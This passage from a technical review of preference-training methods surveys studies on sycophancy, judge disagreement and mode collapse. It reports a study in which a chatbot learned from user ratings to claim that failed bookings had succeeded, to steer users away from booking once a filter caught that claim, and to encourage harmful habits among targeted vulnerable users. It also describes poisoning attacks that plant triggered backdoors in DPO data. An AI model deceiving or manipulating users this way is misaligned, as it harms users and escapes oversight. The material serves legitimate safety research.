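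Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, but users could not see this and gave low ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of booking. In the conversations about personal struggles, it learned to encourage the habits users were struggling with.

All the users in these first experiments rewarded such behavior, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users reward good advice instead. When only 2 percent were vulnerable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while treating everyone else normally. It told the two groups apart by notes on each user's character. It learned to do so even when the groups, now equal in size, differed only in their favorite color. When the opening messages contained no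 clue, it relied on the rest of the conversation, and behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with other users.

Scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity barely reflected the change and often stayed the same. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the scores matched the original model's. Williams and colleagues also mixed existing safety data into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total. This improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior.

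The chatbot in this experiment exploited the users' own ratings, as there was no learned reward model with errors to exploit. In preliminary tests, a simpler method that only fine-tuned the model on the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. This supports Williams and colleagues' view that the cause is the feedback and not KTO.

The procedure differs from ordinary offline training, however, because the chatbot produced new responses in every round. Training could therefore reveal which tactics worked. With a single fixed dataset, KTO can reinforce only manipulation already present in the responses. A company that retrains its chatbot on user ratings after each release would repeat the cycle that Williams and colleagues simulated.

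The study by Williams and colleagues is also limited because it had no real users and some of its settings were artificial. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and co-authors as evidence from real people. In that study, RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

### Poisoned labels

Some wrong labels may be deliberate. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) corrupted part of a public dataset of 42,537 preference pairs and used DPO to train three models of about 7 billion parameters each on it. They mainly tested attacks that teach a model to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt.

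When the corrupted pairs were chosen at random, the attack worked once they made up about 4 to 5 percent of the data, similar to the threshold an earlier study had found for PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues also compared the two methods directly, with 10 percent of the data corrupted, and found similar effects, so by this measure removing the reward model makes no difference.

DPO was much more vulnerable when the attacker could choose the most influential pairs. On Llama 2, corrupting 0.5 percent of the data this way, or about 212 pairs, did roughly as much harm as corrupting 4 percent at random, according to GPT-4's ratings. On the other two models, the attacker needed to corrupt between 0.5 and 1 percent.

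Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast the 0.5 percent with at least 4 percent for PPO, but the first figure is for selected pairs and the second is for random ones. They have some reason to think PPO is more resistant to attack. In the earlier study, choosing pairs by the gap between their rewards did not make attacks on PPO more efficient, and they suspect that learning in two stages offers some protection. But they did not develop an attack equally tailored to PPO, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the attack.

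Attacks without a trigger were far harder, requiring an attacker to corrupt about 25 percent of the data even when choosing which pairs to corrupt. A higher β made the models more resistant, though it also limits what they learn from honest labels. Most of the filters that Pathmanathan and colleagues tried failed to detect the corrupted pairs.

### Learning from pairs of weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that training data need not come from a source better than the model. It proposes that a model can improve by learning the difference, or delta, between two responses, even if both are worse than what it can already produce.

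In a small experiment, Geng and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses that contained only two or three sections with bold headings. The original model wrote an average of 5.9 such sections per response.

| Training | Sections per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with three sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, three sections preferred to two | 81.1 |
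| DPO, two sections preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three sections in both responses | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning made the model imitate the examples, while DPO trained it to produce more sections, and it turned nearly every word into a heading, far beyond anything in the data. The reversed and equal pairs show that the result depended on the direction of the preference.

The main experiment applied this to general ability. It started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had not yet undergone preference training. The developers of Tülu 3 had built its preference data by collecting responses from strong models and paying about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The larger model's response always counted as better, so nobody judged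 the individual pairs.

Tülu's average across 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 when it was trained on the original preference data. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged only 57.5, but it beat Tülu on seven of the benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1 and Tülu scored 31.2. Some of Tülu's gain may therefore have come from imitating a model that was better on those benchmarks.

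A weaker pairing gives cleaner evidence, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote the chosen responses averaged 45.8 and beat Tülu on only one benchmark, MATH. Training Tülu to prefer that model's responses to those of a 0.5-billion-parameter model still raised Tülu's average to 59.3. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, Tülu improved from 76.0 to 79.8, although the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 66.2.

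Geng and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the student and its two teachers are each a simple yes-or-no classifier. Let α₀, α_c and α_r measure how closely the student, the teacher behind the chosen answers and the teacher behind the rejected answers agree with the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. The student improves, given enough dimensions and suitable training settings, if

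(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · s > 0

Here, s measures how much the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing errors. In high dimensions s is usually small. If α is 0.6 for the student and 0.3 and 0.1 for the teachers, the student is right about 70 percent of the time and the teachers 60 and 53 percent. The first term is still positive, at 0.128, so two poor teachers can improve a better student. Training can help even when individual labels are wrong, as long as the chosen answers are right more often than the rejected ones.

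In the example with A and B, this last condition fails because the preferred response is worse on average, so α_c is below α_r and the first term becomes negative. Geng and colleagues also tested reversed labels on a language model. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller model, its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the preference reversed, it fell to 63.2. Correct rankings don't always help, either. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, possibly because the rejected responses were much better than its own.

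The results show that a model can surpass the responses it learns from, but not that it can surpass the judgment about which response is better. The rule that larger models are better is also a judgment. It is reliable for mathematics, code and factual questions, where tests with known answers have confirmed it many times, and it saves labor because nobody has to check the individual answers. But on a task where people cannot tell which of two sources is better, they have no basis for choosing which one to prefer. Geng and colleagues suggest that labels on human-level work might one day help train superhuman models, and leave this to future research.

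The Allen Institute for AI later used the method to train its open model Olmo 3. It trained the 7-billion-parameter version to prefer responses from Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, to those from Qwen3-0.6B. Because the preferred responses were not weak, this is evidence that the rule is practical, but not that weak supervision is enough.

### Sycophancy after preference training

The same rule can give correct judgments about one quality and incorrect judgments about another. A larger model may be better at mathematics and also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Casper and colleagues had already listed sycophancy among the problems of RLHF, though they considered it unclear how much RLHF contributes to it.

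Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a slight bias in the judgments can become a large one in the policy. Their result concerns the best policy under the RLHF objective, which is also DPO's target. Let p be the probability that the reference model endorses a user's false claim. Training changes this probability by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over responses that endorse the claim, m₀ is the same average over those that do not, and Z is the partition function. Suppose p is 20 percent and judges prefer the endorsing response 55 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, RLHF and DPO raise the probability of endorsing the claim to 65 percent. IPO raises it to 29 percent. If the reference model almost never endorses the claim, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the change is small.

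Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from increasing. DPO has no separate reward score to subtract it from, so developers would have to build the penalty into the loss or change the data.

The bias may also be invisible in individual pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, and followed each with 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" Olmo 3 gave in 12 percent of the time before DPO and 32 percent afterwards. A later stage of reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

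Olmo 3's preference data consisted of 125,000 pairs labeled by model size, 125,000 pairs chosen by GPT-4.1 from the responses of 23 models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. Blank and colleagues trained new models on each part separately. Training on the size-labeled pairs alone gave a rate of 35 percent, while training on the GPT-judged pairs produced less than half of the full dataset's increase. When they reversed the labels on the size-labeled pairs, the rate fell to 0.6 percent, well below its starting level. Both runs used the same prompts and responses, so the labels must have caused the difference.

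Of the two models that wrote the responses, Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the log of the ratio between the probabilities the two models give a response. DPO therefore rewards whatever the first model does more often than the second, including behavior nobody meant to reward. Blank and colleagues trained 15 further models on responses from different pairs of models. The log of the ratio between each pair's sycophancy rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the results.

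Checking the labels one by one would have revealed little to correct. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and the model never gave in wrongly in any of them. An AI judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9 percent of chosen responses and 6.4 percent of rejected ones. When just one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was chosen only 10.6 percent of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs identified as most suspicious by a method that had worked for another unwanted behavior did not reduce the sycophancy.

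Changing the loss did not help either. KTO, SimPO, ORPO and two versions of anchored preference optimization all produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. So did a method that Blank and colleagues call IPO. They cite a 2025 paper for it, so it may not be the IPO of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, which suggests that the contrast between chosen and rejected responses matters more than the chosen responses. Blank and colleagues did not test RLHF with a separate reward model on these pairs, so their results do not show whether it would have done better.

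In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and the smaller open model SmolLM3 after each stage of training. The table gives sycophancy scores just before and after the preference stage, which used DPO for the first two models and anchored preference optimization for SmolLM3.

| Test | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 |
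|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Spares the user's feelings when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, which used 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference stage. But many of those examples came from commercial models that had already undergone preference training, so Yang and colleagues cannot rule out that preference training contributed indirectly.

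For Olmo 3, Blank and colleagues found a rise of 20 points on a test of giving in to pressure, while Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points on a different test. Both results could be right, since the second test used open-ended mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful objections, and Olmo 3 already gave in 60 percent of the time before DPO.

The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Three of the four increases in the table are in Olmo 3, the model trained on pairs labeled by size. Both studies also found that Tülu 3, whose pairs came from many models and a GPT-4o judge, became slightly less likely to give in after DPO. When Blank and colleagues trained Tülu 3 on new pairs labeled by size, it gave in more than twice as often. DPO's effect on sycophancy therefore depends on how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones, which may not be the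 difference the developers had in mind.

### Labels from AI judges

Many preference datasets now contain few or no human judgments. Casper and colleagues note that even some people paid to provide labels use chatbots to produce them. AI judges can label hundreds of thousands of pairs cheaply, and they don't get tired or have a financial incentive to rush.

It is unclear whether language models judge responses better than human annotators do. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65 percent of the time. The contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons, though on different material. Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, which had been labeled by a simple rule that prefers the larger model's response regardless of content. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5 percent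 of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average benchmark score of 62.9, against 63.4 for the rule's labels.

The judge may matter more for qualities that the benchmarks do not measure. In Olmo 3, the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophancy than those labeled by size. Blank and colleagues attribute this mainly to the variety of models that wrote the responses, which makes it less likely that one very sycophantic model supplies all the chosen ones. The GPT-judged pairs still increased sycophancy somewhat. The researchers explain this by suggesting that more capable models tend to be both more sycophantic and better at writing responses a judge will choose.

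An AI judge can also check human feedback. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of KTO. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In conversations about personal struggles and politics, the filter caught most harmful examples, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the judge's input included the failed bookings, and its instructions defined hiding errors from the user as deception. The filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to steer users away from booking, which the filter often missed.

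Using a single AI judge also changes the pattern of mistakes. People overlook different things, so some of their errors cancel out and others show up as disagreement. A model that labels every pair may repeat the same mistake, which leaves a unanimous preference for the wrong response in the data. DPO has no finite target for a unanimous preference, so it pushes the policy further toward the mistake as training continues.

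## Judges who disagree, and the loss of variety

Labels can also conflict when nobody has made a mistake. One person may want blunt criticism of a poem while another wants gentle encouragement. Preference datasets usually mix such choices without recording who made them. RLHF, DPO, IPO and KTO then each train a single policy on the mixture.

### Two groups in one dataset

Suppose a chatbot can give a blunt reply or a gentle one. Sixty percent of judges prefer the blunt reply by 2 points of reward, and the other 40 percent prefer the gentle reply by 6. If each judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards, the majority picks the blunt reply 88 percent of the time and the minority picks the gentle one 99.8 percent of the time. In the pooled data, the blunt reply wins 53 percent of comparisons. But the gentle reply's average reward across all judges is 1.2 points higher.

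DPO learns one implicit reward for everyone. When the blunt reply wins 53 percent of comparisons, both DPO and RLHF's reward model fit a gap of about 0.12 points in its favor. The gap reflects how often each reply won, but not the existence of two groups, and almost nothing about how much the minority cared. If the minority preferred the gentle reply by 60 points instead of 6, the blunt reply would still win 53 percent of comparisons. The labels would also be the same if every judge preferred the blunt reply by 0.12 points.

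The table shows where each method ends up if β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both replies equally often.

| Training | Probability of the blunt reply |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| IPO on the pooled labels | 57% |
| RLHF or DPO on the pooled labels | 76% |
| KTO on the pooled labels | approaches 100% |
| Best policy for the judges' average reward | under 0.001% |

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) derives how much each judge counts in a pooled Bradley-Terry fit. If rewards are linear in some features of the responses, and the differences in features between paired responses are Gaussian, the fitted reward is proportional to a weighted average of the judges' rewards. Each judge's weight is the average variance of that judge's choices, so judges who always choose the same way have almost no weight. In the example, the variance is 0.105 for a majority judge and 0.0025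 for a minority judge.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a judge who "cares more" has a larger reward gap between two responses. A large gap means only that the judge chooses very consistently, which could reflect deep feeling or just a careful reading of the instructions. Taking the average reward as the goal also assumes that a point of reward is worth the same to every judge. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) adopt this goal in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, but they call how to combine people's rewards a social and policy question.

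### What the pooled reward measures

Shirali and colleagues prove that, when judgments on more than two responses are pooled and data is unlimited, DPO's implicit reward ranks the responses by their Borda count. This score from voting theory is the probability that a random judge prefers a response to an alternative drawn at random from the dataset. Their analysis builds on an earlier result about RLHF and also applies to RLHF's reward model. IPO uses the Borda count as its objective.

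When judges disagree, DPO's ranking of responses depends on which alternatives are in the data. In one example, half the judges give two responses rewards of 6 and 1, and the other half give them 3 and 9. The second response has the higher average, and DPO ranks it first. But if the dataset also includes a third response, which every judge values at 2 and nobody likes best, DPO ranks the first response above the second, with Borda counts of 0.62 and 0.55. More comparisons would not help, since the example already assumes an unlimited number for every response.

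Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer served as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top answer for 136.

They also prove that no method can learn how responses rank by average reward from anonymous comparisons if there are at least two responses, at least two types of judge and a continuous model of choice. This limit applies to RLHF as much as to DPO, because the necessary information is missing from the data.

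*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that one comparison per judge cannot identify what types of judge exist, even with infinitely many judges. For example, if half the judges have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, every comparison splits evenly, whatever those tastes are. The types can be identified if each judge instead picks the best of three responses. That result assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the features vary enough, that judges' tastes are unrelated to the responses they see, and that the distribution of tastes does not have very heavy tails. Many varied comparisons from each judge would also work, so the "necessity of ternary preferences" in the paper's subtitle holds only when each judge answers once.

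Judges of the same type may appear to disagree when they have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that judges who must pick a winner cannot report a tie, so an even split may come from people with no preference.

### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss from pooling as the ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could give the judges to the average utility the trained policy gives them. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations. In the example with blunt and gentle replies, let the minority's 6-point preference equal 1 unit of utility. Always giving the gentle reply then yields an average of 0.4 and always giving the blunt one yields 0.2, so a policy trained to always give the blunt reply has a ratio of 2.

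The analysis assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each judge follows a Bradley-Terry model, with utility gaps multiplied by a number k. A higher k means that choices follow utilities more reliably. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, with unlimited comparisons and a policy that can take any form. Under these assumptions DPO is equivalent to RLHF, so every result applies to both. The table gives the results for large k.

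| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per judge | At least k/2 | At least k/2 |
| Nash learning | k/2 | k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between k and k²/4 | At least exponential in k |

The exact form of the k/2 limit is (k/2)(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)), or about 2.5 when k is 5. If each judge makes several comparisons, the limit still holds for any method that gives no more than an equal share of probability to a response that loses to all the others.

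Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit without fitting a reward. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy within the permitted distance of the reference model. One of those opponents is the policy with the highest average utility, and the average utility of a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against that one cannot be too much lower. Nash learning would not help the minority in the two-reply example, though, because it would favor the blunt reply, which wins 53 percent of comparisons.

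The exponential result for RLHF and DPO comes from an example with three possible responses, a, b and c. Nearly everyone likes c best and likes a slightly, while a tiny minority likes only b. Most comparisons in the data involve c, and Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that b beats c slightly more often than a does. The pooled fit therefore gives b a higher reward than a, although a has far higher average utility. If the reference model almost never produces c, a policy that must stay close to that model is effectively limited to a and b, and it produces b. Pooling can therefore err in favor of a tiny minority.

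This is a worst case, and it requires comparison data very different from the reference model's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether distortion can be as severe when the data matches those responses. They also show that distortion can be unlimited at a given k if pairs of responses are not drawn independently. Whichever method they use, developers who train on a dataset written by other models are closer to the conditions of these proofs than those who collect judgments on their own model's responses.

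### Whether IPO or KTO protects minorities

IPO drops the assumption that judges' combined choices fit a single Bradley-Terry model. Shirali and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail when judges disagree, even if each judge follows a Bradley-Terry model.

IPO instead uses the probability of winning, which counts a strong preference and a mild one almost equally. Its result in the two-reply example is milder only because it moves less from the reference model at the same β, and it doesn't recover what the minority wants. If the reference model already gave the blunt reply 90 percent of the time, IPO would raise that to 92. In the example with a, b and c, IPO would also choose b over a, since b wins more of its comparisons.

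Ethayarajh and colleagues base their argument for KTO on contradictory labels, where judges disagree about which of two responses is better. They show that DPO's best policy can still give the higher probability to the response that loses most comparisons, if the reference model made that response likely enough relative to the winner. If the winner takes 60 percent of the comparisons and β is 0.1, the reference model would have to make the loser more than 58 times as likely as the winner. KTO's updates, with equal weights on good and bad examples, always make the majority's choice relatively more likely, which Ethayarajh and colleagues count as better worst-case behavior.

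KTO is worse for a minority than DPO. When judges mark a response good with frequency p and bad otherwise, the part of KTO's loss that training can change is proportional to 2p − 1. A 53 percent majority therefore pushes the policy in the same direction as a unanimous one, with 6 percent of the force. DPO stops pushing when its implicit reward matches the 53 percent, but KTO has no such stopping point. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not capture how strongly judges feel either, because a thumbs-down counts the same from someone deeply offended as from someone mildly disappointed.

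### Using information about the judges

Chidambaram and colleagues propose a version of DPO that looks for hidden groups of judges. It starts with several copies of the reference model, one for each assumed group. It uses each judge's choices to estimate the probability that the judge belongs to each group, then trains every copy on all the data, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. A further procedure combines the copies into one policy by reducing the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it loses by not having its own policy.

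They tested the first procedure on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Accuracy is the share of test comparisons that the best copy for each personality ranked correctly.

| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Hidden groups, two-way choices | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Hidden groups, three-way choices | 58% | 58% | 63% |
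| Separate DPO models with known groups | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Three-way choices improved results for the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to results with known groups remained. The combined policy's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO, on simulated answers based on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan.

The fix by Aouad and colleagues needs no information about individuals. It replaces the logistic loss with one that depends only on whether the reward ranks each pair the way the judge did. This recovers the ranking by average reward if judges' tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. On simulated people, it reduced disagreement with the population-average ranking from 12 to 8 percent of pairs. In the two-reply example, the tastes are not symmetric, and the method would still choose the blunt reply.

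Shirali and colleagues show that, with much better data, a modified DPO loss can learn the best policy for the average reward. Suppose a judge of every type labels every pair, the types are equally common, and the model trains only on pairs where all the judges agree. On those pairs, the odds that the judges chose one response over the other depend only on the sum of their reward gaps. For example, if there are two types, and one favors a reply by 2 points while the other opposes it by 6, they will agree on rejecting it e⁴, or about 55, times as often as on choosing it.

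The drawback is that all the other pairs go unused. Shirali and colleagues consider direct losses that depend on the responses only through the policy and the reference model. They prove that, with more than three types of judge, any such loss that reliably finds this policy must ignore pairs on which the judges disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type of judge, averaging the scores, relabeling the data and then running DPO. Explicit reward models have an advantage here because developers can average the rewards before they train the policy.

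Another test of the unanimous labels, on Llama-3-8B, used simulated judges who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The labels raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4 to 71.7 percent for DPO's implicit reward and from 89.6 to 93.9 percent for a separate reward model. The difference between the two kinds of reward was about five times as large as the gain from unanimous labels.

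### Why training narrows the range of answers

When judges disagree, a policy could in principle serve them by varying its answers, but training tends to remove that variety. In the example from Casper and colleagues, an answer preferred 60 percent of the time ended up with a 98 percent probability under both RLHF and DPO.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace this narrowing to the objective. Dividing the formula for the best policy at one response by the same formula at another gives

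π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [ π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] · e^((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β)

Small differences in reward become large differences in probability. When β is 0.1, a reward advantage of half a point multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by 148. If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio stays the same as in the reference model, so a good but unusual answer remains unusual at any β. DPO aims for the same optimal policy as RLHF, so replacing PPO with DPO avoids neither effect. IPO limits the first effect because its reward cannot exceed 1, but it does not remove the second.

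The KL penalty can also preserve variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity declines continuously without it. But with a weak penalty, small differences in reward still dominate.

Judges may add to the narrowing by preferring familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and identify it as a cause of mode collapse. Because the bias is in the data, it would operate even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimization. Suppose familiarity adds α log π_ref(y|x) to a judge's reward. The best policy then raises the reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, a response that was four times as probable as an equally good alternative becomes sixteen times as probable.

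Collapse is not inevitable, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, give answers more varied than the human answers they should match.

### Measurements of lost variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through each stage of its training. It samples 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measures how much they differ in meaning. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

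| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38 | 34 |

DPO removed more than a third of the diversity that the Instruct model still had, but only about a tenth of what the Think model had. Karouzos and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the earlier training stage, where the Think model had learned from the answers of just two other models, which left little diversity for DPO to remove. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity.

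Some of the loss is welcome, since a model that stops making mistakes also stops giving varied wrong answers. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10 percent of the lost diversity came from narrowing among correct answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, the figure was 83 percent. In creative writing, both versions lost 63 percent of their diversity, while an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. On prompts from PRISM, a dataset with many contested topics, the Think model lost 78 percent. The measurements do not show which viewpoints disappeared, or whether they were minority opinions.

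Sampling more randomly may not bring the variety back. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among several options, and more than 94 percent of calls returned the same one. For some prompts, the favored option was over a million times as probable as the alternative, a gap too large to correct with any temperature setting the developers allow. The paper links this to instruction training in general rather than DPO specifically.

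It is harder to say whether DPO narrows a model's output more than PPO does. Karouzos and colleagues cite one study in which RLHF reduced diversity, both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts, and another, on story writing, in which DPO caused the steepest drop in diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, the reverse of what happened in Olmo 3's Think version. These studies differ in their models, data and tasks.

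Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage is a poor substitute for PPO because it used a different algorithm, relied on automatically checked answers, and had no KL penalty. When its developers applied this kind of training directly to the base model, the model kept 93 percent of its diversity, but its accuracy on GSM8K was only 50 to 61 percent, compared with 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think. RLHF and DPO share an optimum, so any difference between them when trained on the same judgments would have to come from how far each falls short of it.

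## Replacing the reward model with an implicit one

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response, which no real language model can do. Reward models can't represent every reward function either. When the policy or the reward model is limited in this way, DPO and RLHF can produce different policies, even with unlimited, error-free preference labels.

### Four cases

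Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, distinguish cases by what the reward model and the policy can represent. The reward class is the set of reward functions the reward model can express under some setting of its parameters, and the policy class is the equivalent set for the policy. The reward class is adequate if it contains the true reward function, and the policy class is adequate if it contains the best policy for that reward. Shi and colleagues judge every trained policy by RLHF's objective, with the true reward in place of a learned one. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, so any difference in performance must come from the limits of the networks.

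| Reward class | Policy class | Better method | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Neither | Same optimum by a different path |
| Adequate | Inadequate | RLHF, or neither | May fail to close the gap |
| Inadequate | Adequate | DPO, or neither | Not needed to reach the optimum |
| Inadequate | Inadequate | No fixed order | Can beat both if the two classes express the same rewards |

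A small example shows how either method can do worse than the other. A prompt has three possible responses, two good ones with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy is constrained so that the log-probability of the bad response always equals the average of the good responses' log-probabilities. It can therefore make the bad response rare only by making one of the good ones even rarer.

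Judges split evenly between the two good responses and prefer either of them to the bad one 73 percent of the time. DPO fits all these percentages at once. But raising one good response's implicit reward relative to the bad one lowers the other's by the same amount. The best fit leaves all three responses equally likely, so DPO does not change the policy. This is true for any β and any size of reward.

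RLHF first learns the correct rewards and then looks for the best policy within the limitation. With β at 0.1, that policy puts almost all the probability on one of the good responses and reaches an objective of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DPO. This reduces variety, since RLHF drops one good response to get rid of the bad one.

Now suppose the policy is unrestricted and the reward model has the limitation instead, so the bad response's reward must equal the average of the other two. The reward model's best fit gives all three the same reward. PPO then has no difference in reward to optimize, so the policy stays at 0.67, while DPO reaches the true optimum of 0.96.

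Reward models are often smaller than the policies they train. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion. Shi and colleagues nevertheless argue that, at equal size, the policy class is more likely to be inadequate. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy writes one token at a time, so its probability for each token has to reflect everything that might follow. If s is the prompt and the text so far, and t is the next token, the best policy is proportional to

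π_ref(t|s) · e^(q(s, t)/β), where q(s, t) = β log E[ e^(r/β) ]

The average E is taken over all the ways the reference model might complete the response after t. Even a simple reward, such as one point for an answer without insults, becomes a complicated function of what the reference model tends to write next. RLHF's policy also has to represent this function, but its reward model does not. DPO computes its reward from the policy's token probabilities, so if the policy cannot represent q, the reward is wrong too.

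Online DPO, which labels fresh responses from the current policy, does not always solve the problem. Shi and colleagues tested it on a version of the three-response example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, in which the policy could move only a limited distance. They chose which responses to compare using a scheme designed to make online DPO's updates resemble RLHF's, but online DPO still settled on the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO. The resemblance depends on the policy fitting the true rewards closely, which this policy could not do.

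They then changed the rewards to 24, 12 and 0 and gave the reward model the same limitation as the policy. RLHF and ordinary DPO now reached the same policy, and online DPO found a better one. RLHF fits its imperfect reward model to the reference model's responses, before anyone knows which responses the trained policy will give, whereas online DPO keeps correcting its rewards for the responses the policy currently gives. Both findings are numerical results for single examples, so they show that these outcomes can happen but not how often.

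When both classes are inadequate and one is larger than the other, either RLHF or DPO can perform better. Some of the examples that prove this are very artificial. In one, the reward model class contains only one function. In another, a more flexible reward model makes RLHF worse than DPO, but only by about five millionths of a point.

Shi and colleagues also ran small experiments with GPT-2-large, using an existing model of harmlessness as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, but lost whenever the reward model was limited, whether or not the policy was too.

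They also cite the film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues as a case of a weak reward model, but DPO outperformed PPO in that experiment even when PPO used the true reward.

### How many judgments each method needs

With limited data, the methods can differ even when both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues demonstrate this with a task in which the policy writes just two tokens. The reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of the text. There are d features, but for the first token only k of them have any effect on the reward, and k is much smaller than d. Both methods learn from the same n preference pairs. The error is the average over those pairs of

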